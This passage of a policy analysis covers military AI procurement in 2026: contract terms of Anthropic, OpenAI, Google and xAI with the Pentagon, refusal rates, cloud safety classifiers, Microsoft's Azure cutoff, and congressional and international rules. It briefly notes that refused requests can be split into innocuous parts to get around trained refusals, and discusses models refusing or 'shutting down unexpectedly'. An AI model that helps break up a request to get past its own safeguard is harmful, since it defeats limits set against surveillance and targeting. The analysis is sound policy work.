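A developer that keeps its weights private doesn't need anyone's consent to refuse a sale, though the government might be able to compel one under the Defense Production Act, a use of the law that is untested. The developer can also sell one component and hold back the rest. According to Axios, OpenAI's bid in the Pentagon's contest for drone swarm software covered only translating voice commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. Such a limit is fairly easy to check, because the component has a known input and output. But another company's software then carries out the instructions, so OpenAI would still be contributing to the swarm.

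The type of contract affects what a developer can do later. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that federal agencies most often buy AI as ordinary software on commercial terms. The seller's usual usage policy is then the natural starting point. The Pentagon's 2025 awards were "other transaction agreements", which have hardly any default terms. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the guardrails and dispute procedure in such an agreement are whatever the parties negotiate. Even under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects must typically keep working and seek compensation afterwards. Tillipman concludes that the contractor's remedies generally come too late to prevent the contested use.

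Selling through an integrator further weakens the developer's position. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Anthropic's military usage policy as one that the Pentagon's "platform partners" agreed to. If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic's most direct complaint might well have been against a partner it depended on for access to the Pentagon.

### What each company's terms permit

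The wording of Anthropic's exclusions comes from the court's order, and OpenAI published the main clauses of its agreement. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware quote Google's contract, and Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports the standard xAI accepted.

| Developer | Operative words | Beyond existing law? | Who interprets them first | Developer's remedy |
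|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the break | "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" | Yes, on both | In practice the user | Withhold the next model |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | "all lawful purposes"; not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" | Probably on purchased data, hardly on weapons | The government | Filter requests, or terminate |
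| Google, April 2026 | "any lawful government purpose"; "should not be used for" two purposes | No | The government | None in the quoted wording |
| xAI, February 2026 | "all lawful use" | No | The government | None reported |

Anthropic's exclusions went further than the law, which allows autonomous weapons. The law also allows the use of AI to analyse Americans' data bought from brokers, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026). But the court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither see nor block a forbidden use. The terms depended on users interpreting them as Anthropic did and choosing to comply.

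OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids much less than it seems to. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause has no effect where no rule requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each strike.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing and verification cites the weapons directive by date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy next year, OpenAI would have a good argument for keeping the old testing requirements and a weaker one for keeping the old rule on human control.

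The surveillance clause improved after the public backlash. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", so one could argue that records anyone can buy aren't private and that a programme with any internal rules isn't unconstrained. According to Axios, Sam Altman went back to Emil Michael to rework it. The version OpenAI published on 2 March covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It therefore addresses the practice that worried Amodei most, and its promise about purchased data probably goes further than any statute.

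Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the new language. First, it begins "Consistent with applicable laws". This phrase could simply reinforce the ban, but she reads it as referring back to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. Second, the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts and the answer includes profiles of forty Americans, the clause may not apply, because the analyst did not set out to watch them. Amodei had raised this danger of "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended" in his emails to the Pentagon.

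The amendment also helps OpenAI by recording that "the Department understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with purchased data, which would make it awkward for Pentagon lawyers to argue the opposite later. OpenAI also announced that the department had affirmed that the National Security Agency and its other intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement, but that assurance is not in the clauses OpenAI quoted. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week only raised more questions about how willing it was to do the government's bidding.

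Google's contract names two purposes that the model "should not be used for": mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers normally write "shall not" to create a duty, and "should not" reads more like advice. Google also gave up any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, then still at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He seems to be right about the quoted words. In a public statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security.

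xAI agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems without any reported exclusion, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon later accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). On paper Google sounds much more cautious than xAI. In law, the Pentagon's freedom to use the two models may be nearly the same.

### How the model responds

Training is the only restriction that stays with a model on a network its developer can't reach. An installed copy of Claude doesn't change, so it will tend to keep refusing the requests it refused on delivery, no matter who interprets the contract. The Pentagon is aware of this, and in his January memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that could restrict lawful military uses. Tillipman thinks officials can reasonably read that as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration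 has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies, under which a model could not refuse work because of its maker's "discretionary policies".

The Intercept found a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 agreement. That request is consistent with the memorandum. OpenAI says it rejected those words, and on 28 February it wrote that it had always been unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. If the signed amendment did contain the phrase, the February statement would be hard to defend.

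A refusal rate is also a poor contract term, because it counts every refusal alike. Suppose a model declines 30 of 1,000 requests, 27 by mistake and 3 because the developer means to block them. Correcting the mistakes lowers the rate to 0.3 per cent, and the developer can reach zero only by removing the other three refusals too. A contract that rewards the lowest rate therefore encourages the developer to give up the refusals it cares about. A better clause would commit the developer to fixing mistaken refusals and list the kinds of request the model will still refuse, so that the Pentagon could test for those refusals before accepting the model.

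Disclosure would also help with a legal problem. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling treated training a model to decline military tasks as a possible supply chain risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The company can make refusals much less unexpected by telling the customer in advance what the model won't do, though the ruling's reasoning would apply even to a refusal that everyone knew about.

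In October 2026 the Pentagon added another constraint on training, through contract templates that carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI" (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Under the order, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs. It targets slanted answers to factual questions, and nobody is known to have applied it to a refusal. But Hegseth has already called Anthropic's position "ideological whims", so a contracting officer might try to apply it that way. The order exempts judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user", which gives developers one more reason to disclose their refusals.

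Whatever the law allows, trained refusals have a practical weakness because a request rarely includes its purpose. A user who is refused a list of people to arrest may still be able to assemble one by asking separately who attended a meeting, where each of them lives, and who is at home in the evening.

### Where the model runs and who watches

OpenAI tries to make up for permissive wording by controlling how the Pentagon runs its model. It serves the model only from the cloud, not on "edge" devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). It also runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers that label requests or answers so that the company can block some of them. OpenAI says this setup lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, and that its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will help.

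OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so the cloud rule excludes them. That is correct for a drone that must keep fighting after it loses its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that can wait a few seconds for instructions. A model in a data centre could choose a building for a cruise missile, and software could send the coordinates to the missile, which would need no AI aboard. The cloud rule therefore makes some autonomous weapons physically impossible, but only the contract and the classifiers restrict the others.

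The companies' terms still differ most on the safety stack. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Anthropic had only a monitor whose scores it couldn't read. OpenAI criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and the court's findings about Claude largely support that criticism. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum to his staff. He wrote it within hours of Anthropic losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, but he may have been right, since outsiders can't find out what the classifiers block.

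Tillipman asks what happens if the safety stack blocks something that the "all lawful purposes" clause permits. The published wording does not settle this. Altman's remarks to his employees, which she quotes, suggest that OpenAI would be reluctant to insist on the block. He told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and hoped that the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that account, the safeguard depends on OpenAI's models being good enough for the Pentagon to tolerate it.

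A cleared engineer who discovers a forbidden use on a classified network can't describe it to journalists or to most colleagues. The engineer can tell cleared managers, who can complain to the customer, tighten a filter or end the contract. That is better than being unable to see how the model is used, which Anthropic accepted, but the engineer's company would be deciding in secret whether to confront one of its most powerful customers.

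### What the public can read

The parties deliberately made very little of this public. Google's terms came out through a press leak, Anthropic's through its lawsuit, and the 2025 agreements through The Intercept's suit under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI published its main clauses voluntarily. Readers found the gap over purchased data within days, and OpenAI went back to the Pentagon to close it. Tillipman dislikes seeing the rules for military surveillance rewritten through a chief executive's social media posts, and she is right that this is a bad way to make policy. But the gap would probably have remained if the clause had been secret, which supports publishing such terms.

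A developer could refuse to sign a contract unless its permitted-use clauses are published. Those clauses don't reveal operations or targets. Publishing them would let staff and customers hold the company to what it has said about them, which matters when a court is unlikely to hear about a breach.

### When to leave

The clearest example of a technology company cutting off a military user involves Microsoft's cloud business rather than a frontier model developer. In August 2025, the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with much of the data held in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Three months earlier, the company had said its reviews found no evidence that Azure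 had been used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

After the report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. They reviewed Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, but not the customer's files. They found support for parts of the report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions. It kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

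By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. It did so within days of the August report, and sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. A customer can replace a storage provider at least as easily as a model. Microsoft's withdrawal denied the unit a service and caused it some trouble, but is not known to have ended the surveillance.

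The case differs from Anthropic's in ways a developer can partly choose. Microsoft could switch the services off because they ran in its own commercial data centres, and it could reconstruct some of the use from its billing and correspondence. Anthropic could do neither with the copy it had handed over. Microsoft still learned of the problem from journalists with sources inside the company and the unit. Its customer was also foreign, so Israel could take its business elsewhere but could not bar Microsoft from American defence work, as the Pentagon tried to do to Anthropic.

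Ending a contract is a crude remedy. Tillipman notes that the use a developer objects to has already happened by then. With the Pentagon, the developer may not be able to leave when it wants to. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A right to suspend one use while the rest continued, which is roughly what Microsoft exercised, would be easier for both sides to accept. OpenAI's filters might allow something similar, but a developer that hands over a copy of its model and has no role in running it can't suspend a single use.

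### Agreeing on a common minimum

Each of these choices has less effect if a rival will sell without the restriction. Altman told his staff he assumed that at least one competitor, xAI, would effectively promise the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." If companies agreed on a common minimum, such as refusing to support surveillance that uses purchased data, those that kept to it would not have to worry about the others selling without that restriction.

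A binding pledge among developers would have to include nearly every capable supplier to be effective. In the earlier illustration, ten suppliers each refuse with a probability of 0.8, and the buyer has an 89 per cent chance of finding one that accepts. If four of them make a binding pledge to refuse, the other six still leave the buyer a chance of 1 − 0.8^6, or 74 per cent. The pledge has more effect if its signatories clearly have the best models, since the Pentagon would have to accept a worse product to escape the limit. A pledge by all the leading developers would also have made Hegseth's threat to exclude Anthropic less credible, because he could hardly exclude them all, though it might have made him more willing to try compulsion.

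Developers had little time in 2026 to agree on common minimum restrictions. On 19 February, an official told Axios that the administration was confident OpenAI and Google would accept all lawful use, though people familiar with the talks thought this far less certain. Four days later, before Hegseth had given Anthropic its deadline, news came that xAI had signed. From then on, the Pentagon would have had a supplier even if the other developers had agreed on common restrictions.

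In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, tried something similar by pledging not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do it. Ghost Robotics, a competitor that sold robot dogs to the US military and had already shown one with a rifle, did not sign. In 2024 a robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's carried a rifle in a Chinese military exercise, although Unitree said it didn't sell to the army. The pledge kept its signatories out of the business of arming robots, but it didn't bind competitors or buyers.

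American competition law is a further obstacle because it forbids competitors to agree on the terms they will offer a customer, and a worthy purpose is not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' code of ethics that banned competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that cheap bids led to unsafe structures. A closer precedent is a 1983 boycott in which about a hundred lawyers in Washington refused to take more court-appointed defence work until the city paid them better. The city gave in within weeks. In 1990 the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal, even though its target was a government and its supporters believed a constitutional right was at stake.

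AI developers could answer that those lawyers wanted more money, whereas developers who joined a shared exclusion would lose sales. The Court has protected a boycott with political aims, by Black residents of a Mississippi county against white merchants, but the residents didn't compete with the merchants or with one another. No court has ruled on a joint refusal by AI companies, and a cautious lawyer would advise against being the first to test the question. There is also a political risk, because the Justice Department, which enforces competition law, represents the Pentagon against Anthropic.

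Developers have safer ways to reach much the same result. Each can set and publish its own limits, and others may follow without any agreement. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, which could create a common standard, and it expects to join a working group of developers, cloud providers and officials that the department plans to convene. But the Pentagon would control that standard and could lower it for every company at once. Competition law also generally protects companies that lobby together, so developers who want the same exclusion can openly ask Congress to enact it. A statute would bind xAI as well.

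## What states can still decide

A law on military AI would apply whichever company supplied the model, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers. But most rules that governments have written or proposed concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Armed forces mostly use frontier models at an earlier stage, to read reports, compare plans and rank targets for a person to approve, so strict rules on autonomous weapons could leave nearly all of that use unaffected.

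### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Their design must leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force.

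Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. At UN talks in 2018, American diplomats said they wanted "appropriate" to be flexible because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. They also said that human judgement need not mean manual control. A captain who switches on an anti-missile gun when an attack seems likely may have exercised enough judgement for the whole engagement, even though the gun then selects its targets.

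The directive's procedure is firmer than its standard. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it. They need evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review the weapon too. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in an urgent case. The defence secretary can also rewrite the directive without Congress's consent, but has to tell Congress about a change within 30 days.

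A language model that ranks targets is not a weapon under these definitions. If an officer picks a building from the model's list and orders a missile strike, the missile counts as semi-autonomous at most because a person selected the target, so the senior review does not normally apply. The directive also excludes cyber operations. It therefore barely addresses most of what Claude did for the Pentagon, or how a school in Minab came to be on a target list.

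President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 reached much further. It told agencies to adopt frontier models faster, and an accompanying framework limited how they could use any kind of AI. The framework prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. For high-impact uses that it allowed, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train the operators and keep an inventory of those uses. Rules like these cover models used to read intelligence reports as well as models inside weapons. But agency heads could waive some of the requirements, and outsiders could not see how agencies applied them to classified work.

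The memorandum's current status is uncertain. It rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, when he also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. A president can withdraw such a memorandum without a vote in Congress and can keep its replacement secret. Even if some of the memorandum remains in force, Hegseth's January 2026 demand for "any lawful use" clauses pushed the Pentagon in the opposite direction.

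Purchasing rules affect general-purpose models most directly, because the Pentagon acquires nearly every model through a contract. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to avoid depending on a single AI vendor and to ensure they could move their data elsewhere. Those instructions exempt national security systems, so the Pentagon largely sets its own terms for classified work. Wei and Shu suggest judging such contracts by whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. They also propose giving the military the right to return to an earlier version of a model if an update makes it worse.

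The Pentagon has moved towards meeting that test by signing agreements with eight companies. Having several suppliers protects a commander against losing a model during a war. It also makes any one supplier's refusal less effective, so this kind of purchasing rule strengthens the state against its vendors without limiting what the state may do.

### The defence bill

Congress's main opportunity to set limits in 2026 is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The two chambers have different versions. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A month later, Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push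 to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The bill was still not law in early December.

Members of Congress also introduced separate bills on military AI, several of them in one week in June. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* both went to the Armed Services Committee. The committee then put substantial parts of Kelly's bill into its defence bill.

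| Proposal | Main provision | Latest known status | Does it reach analysis and planning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Puts the weapons review into law and bans AI from nuclear launch decisions | Passed committee in June | Partly |
| House defence bill | Orders new policy on weapons and on AI that influences the use of force | Passed the House | Yes |
| Kelly bill | Human judgement in the use of force by autonomous weapons | In committee, partly absorbed into the Senate defence bill | Mainly weapons |
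| Schiff bill | Human authority over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | In committee | Mainly weapons |
| Gillibrand bill | Bans AI from nuclear targeting | Introduced in June | Yes, for nuclear targets |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Makes large AI contractors report security incidents and dangerous behaviour | Proposed in October | Yes, through the supplier |

The Senate committee's text has the firmer duties. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The review of autonomous weapons would be in statute, so a defence secretary could no longer cancel it alone. The text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its sponsors don't intend a ban. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the review as covering "AI capabilities" as well as autonomous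 weapons, but duties such as manual control fit a drone better than a model that summarises reports.

Under the testing requirement, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure that systems work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". But the Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office would have to do more testing with far fewer staff.

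The House text has the widest reach of any proposal in the table. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* requires the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within a year. It also requires policy for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including in operational planning and target development. A language model in Maven fits that description almost exactly. The section was in the bill when it left committee, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*.

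But the House text lets the defence secretary decide what the rules require. He would have to write "appropriate" requirements for oversight, testing and record-keeping, and "realistic and combat-effective" ones for human intervention. The text sets no minimum, and the Pentagon would not have to suspend any programme while it writes the new policy. A secretary who thought the present safeguards too strict could comply by loosening them. The Pentagon would at least have to tell Congress twice a year, until the end of 2032, which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. Anyone worried about AI in targeting would be best served by a final law that combined the scope of the House text with the duties in the Senate's.

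Section 1512 of the House text would have the Pentagon aim to put AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public availability. It covers platforms that serve many parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil, at several levels of classification. If it becomes law, military use of a newly released model will be easy to predict, because Congress will have set a target date for adding it.

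Thirty days is short compared with the months of security testing that OpenAI's product went through before it joined GenAI.mil. The section does require adversarial testing, supply-chain checks and a registry of versions, and the deadline is an objective that the Pentagon could miss without penalty. But the yearly reports to Congress would cover progress towards the 30-day objective. The section doesn't require a similar report on how often the models were wrong, so officials would have a stronger incentive to be fast than to be careful.

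Both versions would also require the Pentagon to collect reports of AI failures. The Senate's repository would include near misses, which matter because a wrong target that an analyst catches in time leaves no victims and usually no public record. The Senate committee would require a study of how AI affects the skills soldiers need to keep, and the House bill would require a report on the investigation into the Minab strike. These measures would give Congress evidence that outsiders now lack, but they would not limit what the military may do with a model.

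### Nuclear weapons

In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's text would go further and prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is probably the easiest limit to pass, because members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023 and few officials defend the practice it would forbid.

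The text would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would prohibit. For general-purpose models, this difference matters more than the launch ban, because nobody is known to be planning to let a language model launch a missile. A model could, however, help planners compare targets or draft the options that a president sees in a crisis. The president would still make the decision, but would choose from options that an inconsistent model had helped to write.

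### What suppliers would have to report

In October, Gillibrand and the Republican Jim Banks proposed a bill that would set disclosure rules for the suppliers themselves. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, along with any sabotage, evasion of safeguards or "concerning" behaviour. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours and a serious flaw or worrying conduct within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still correct.

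This would partly solve a problem with the 2025 agreements, under which companies forecast the risks of their own products. A legal duty with a deadline is harder to fulfil with vague assurances. But the companies would still be reporting on themselves, to a Pentagon that wants to use their models. As Vincent describes it, the bill covers the suppliers' security and their models' conduct, and people outside the department would not learn from it how the military uses the models. The threshold might also leave gaps. An agreement like Anthropic's had a ceiling of $200 million but an initial value of about $2 million, so coverage could depend on which figure the Pentagon counts.

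### How bought data made "lawful" a contested word

Neither chamber's defence bill clearly closes the gap in surveillance law that divided Anthropic from the Pentagon. Legal protection for records depends on how the government gets them. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Federal law also restricts what phone and internet companies may voluntarily give the government. But a weather app can sell its users' locations to a data broker, and the broker can sell them to an agency. That federal law mostly doesn't cover brokers, and the Court has never decided whether its warrant rule applies when the government buys records.

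Agencies have interpreted that silence in their own favour. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the 2018 ruling required a warrant for data it bought. The definition of "publicly available" information in the Pentagon's manual on intelligence collection includes information the public can buy. The manual does restrict what Pentagon agencies may collect about Americans and how long they may keep it, but the executive branch wrote those restrictions and can change them.

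A Pentagon lawyer can therefore say in good faith that the department does no unlawful mass surveillance, and a critic can reply that it may lawfully buy data on the movements of millions of people. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it permits whatever the law allows. Toh and Mullins write that the Maven Smart System already holds data from brokers and the open web alongside data from military sensors. This means the integrator has connected purchased data to a platform that uses language models, though it isn't evidence that anyone has used Maven to watch Americans.

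In April 2024 the US House voted 219 to 199 to make agencies get a court order for records they could otherwise buy from brokers, but the Senate never voted on the bill. In 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee chose language that is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. A rule about buying data would limit the military's use of general-purpose models more than a rule about weapons would, because it would apply to analysis itself, whichever company's model was used. Agencies could still analyse what people post publicly.

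### Protecting a supplier that refuses

Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic also raised the question of how far the government may punish a supplier that rejects its terms. Schneier and Sanders think people who dislike such pressure should strengthen the legal protections around procurement. Neither the Senate committee's summary of its AI provisions nor the House subcommittee's text contains such a protection.

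Congress could easily write a narrow amendment to the statute that the D.C. Circuit interpreted, defining a supply chain risk as covert or deceptive interference, as Judge Henderson's dissent understood it. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a company whose terms it disliked, and could still bar contractors from passing those terms on to it. It would lose only the power to treat an open disagreement as a security threat. The amendment would be the most useful change for developers, since a company can't negotiate limits freely if the penalty for failing to agree is exclusion from all defence work, but it would not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier.

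### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that the present Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees could demand the classified contracts, the Pentagon's test results and the full Minab review without the president's agreement, though the Pentagon might resist.

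New statutes are harder to enact because President Trump can veto them, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. The defence bill remains the most likely vehicle because every president wants the money and authority it provides. In June, Republicans on the Senate committee accepted a framework based on a Democratic bill, which suggests that agreement on human judgement and testing is possible. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also urged Congress to act through the defence bill.

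Congress can also enforce a duty with a financial penalty. The House bill would hold back money for the defence secretary's travel until he certifies that the department is giving Congress its execute orders, which direct military operations. A similar condition could apply to late reports on AI and would probably get more attention from a secretary than another deadline.

### What the government could build for itself

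A government that does not want to depend on a few companies could build some of this technology itself. Toh and Mullins would start with the data that models use to produce intelligence, and with staff who can develop and oversee the systems. They admit that this approach would be inefficient and have high initial costs, but the government would have better oversight than it has of rented AI.

The cost depends on what the government builds. Hiring people to test models is cheap by defence standards. Owning the software that connects models to military data costs more, but it would let the Pentagon change suppliers without asking an integrator. The Pentagon can also adapt published models, and according to Schneier and Sanders it had already deployed dozens of them by March 2026, though they are somewhat behind the best closed models.

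Training a frontier model from scratch would be a much larger undertaking. The House bill authorises $25.86 billion for all military science and technology in the 2027 fiscal year, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Google's parent company spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, most of it on servers and data centres. That equipment also serves Google's customers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a public laboratory would have to keep spending on something like that scale to stay near the frontier. It would also have to compete with companies for a small group of researchers, some of whom have already resigned over military work. For most purposes, the money would be better spent on data, testing and expertise.

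Public ownership would not by itself restrain the military. If the government owned its model, there would be no supplier to refuse a use, train the model to refuse it or complain in public. The strong claim, that the state sets the terms, would then be true by definition. Citizens who fear surveillance would benefit only if Congress, courts or inspectors could examine what the government had built, and officials can classify a public system as easily as a private one. Public evaluators would be the safest investment, because they would be useful regardless of who owned the model or what limits Congress chose.

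### Agreements between governments

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Either country could block the result because the conference works by consensus.

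Even a strong treaty from this process would probably miss most uses of frontier models. The definition the experts had been working on covers a weapon, together with its technology, that can select and engage a target without human intervention. A headquarters where an officer approves each of a model's suggestions would fall outside it, even if he spends only ten seconds on each. Governments could add a duty to give that officer enough time and information, but other states would find it very hard to check compliance.

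Political declarations cover more, but they are not binding. In 2023 the United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI, which explicitly includes systems that help commanders make decisions. More than 50 states joined, promising measures such as testing, operator training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia did not join. A separate series of summits produced a blueprint in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 countries endorsed it, but China declined. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China, which have the most capable models, both declined.

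Nuclear command is again the exception. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want, and neither can check whether the other complies. Still, the agreement gives the two governments a shared position that a law such as the Senate committee's ban would reinforce.

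The European Union has the most extensive AI law of any large jurisdiction, but its AI Act exempts AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states insisted on this because the EU treaties leave national security to them. The exemption depends on purpose, so if a French company sells a general-purpose model to both hospitals and the army, the model is still subject to the act's documentation rules, and to risk assessment if it is among the most powerful. The act does not cover the army's use of that model to plan an operation, but it does apply if the police later use the same military system. European armed forces may get models that civilian law has made somewhat safer, but the act does not limit how they use those models for military purposes.

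### Export controls on chips

A state can also try to slow a rival's use of frontier models by denying it the chips that run them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to hold back the Chinese military. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule of 19 November that requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

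Unlike a weapons treaty, chip export controls reach general-purpose models directly, because a model for drafting documents and a model for ranking targets need the same hardware. They are also binding and don't need the rival's consent. But they restrict a Chinese hospital and a Chinese arms maker alike, and a president can loosen them quickly, as Trump did in December 2025 when he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. In early December 2026, Congress was considering adding tighter controls to the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

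The controls work mainly by delaying the next model. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. If the interval grew from six months to twelve, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Three extra months is a modest delay for a military that is still issuing tenders, though it would matter more if each new model were also weaker than it would otherwise have been, or if every Chinese developer slowed down.

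Controls may also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. DeepSeek says Huawei's chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a finished model for a few hundred officers takes far less computing power than training one. The PLA unit that asked for servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system in January 2026 could download the weights for free and would need only a small number of chips. An export rule aimed at large data centres is unlikely to stop the unit from getting them.
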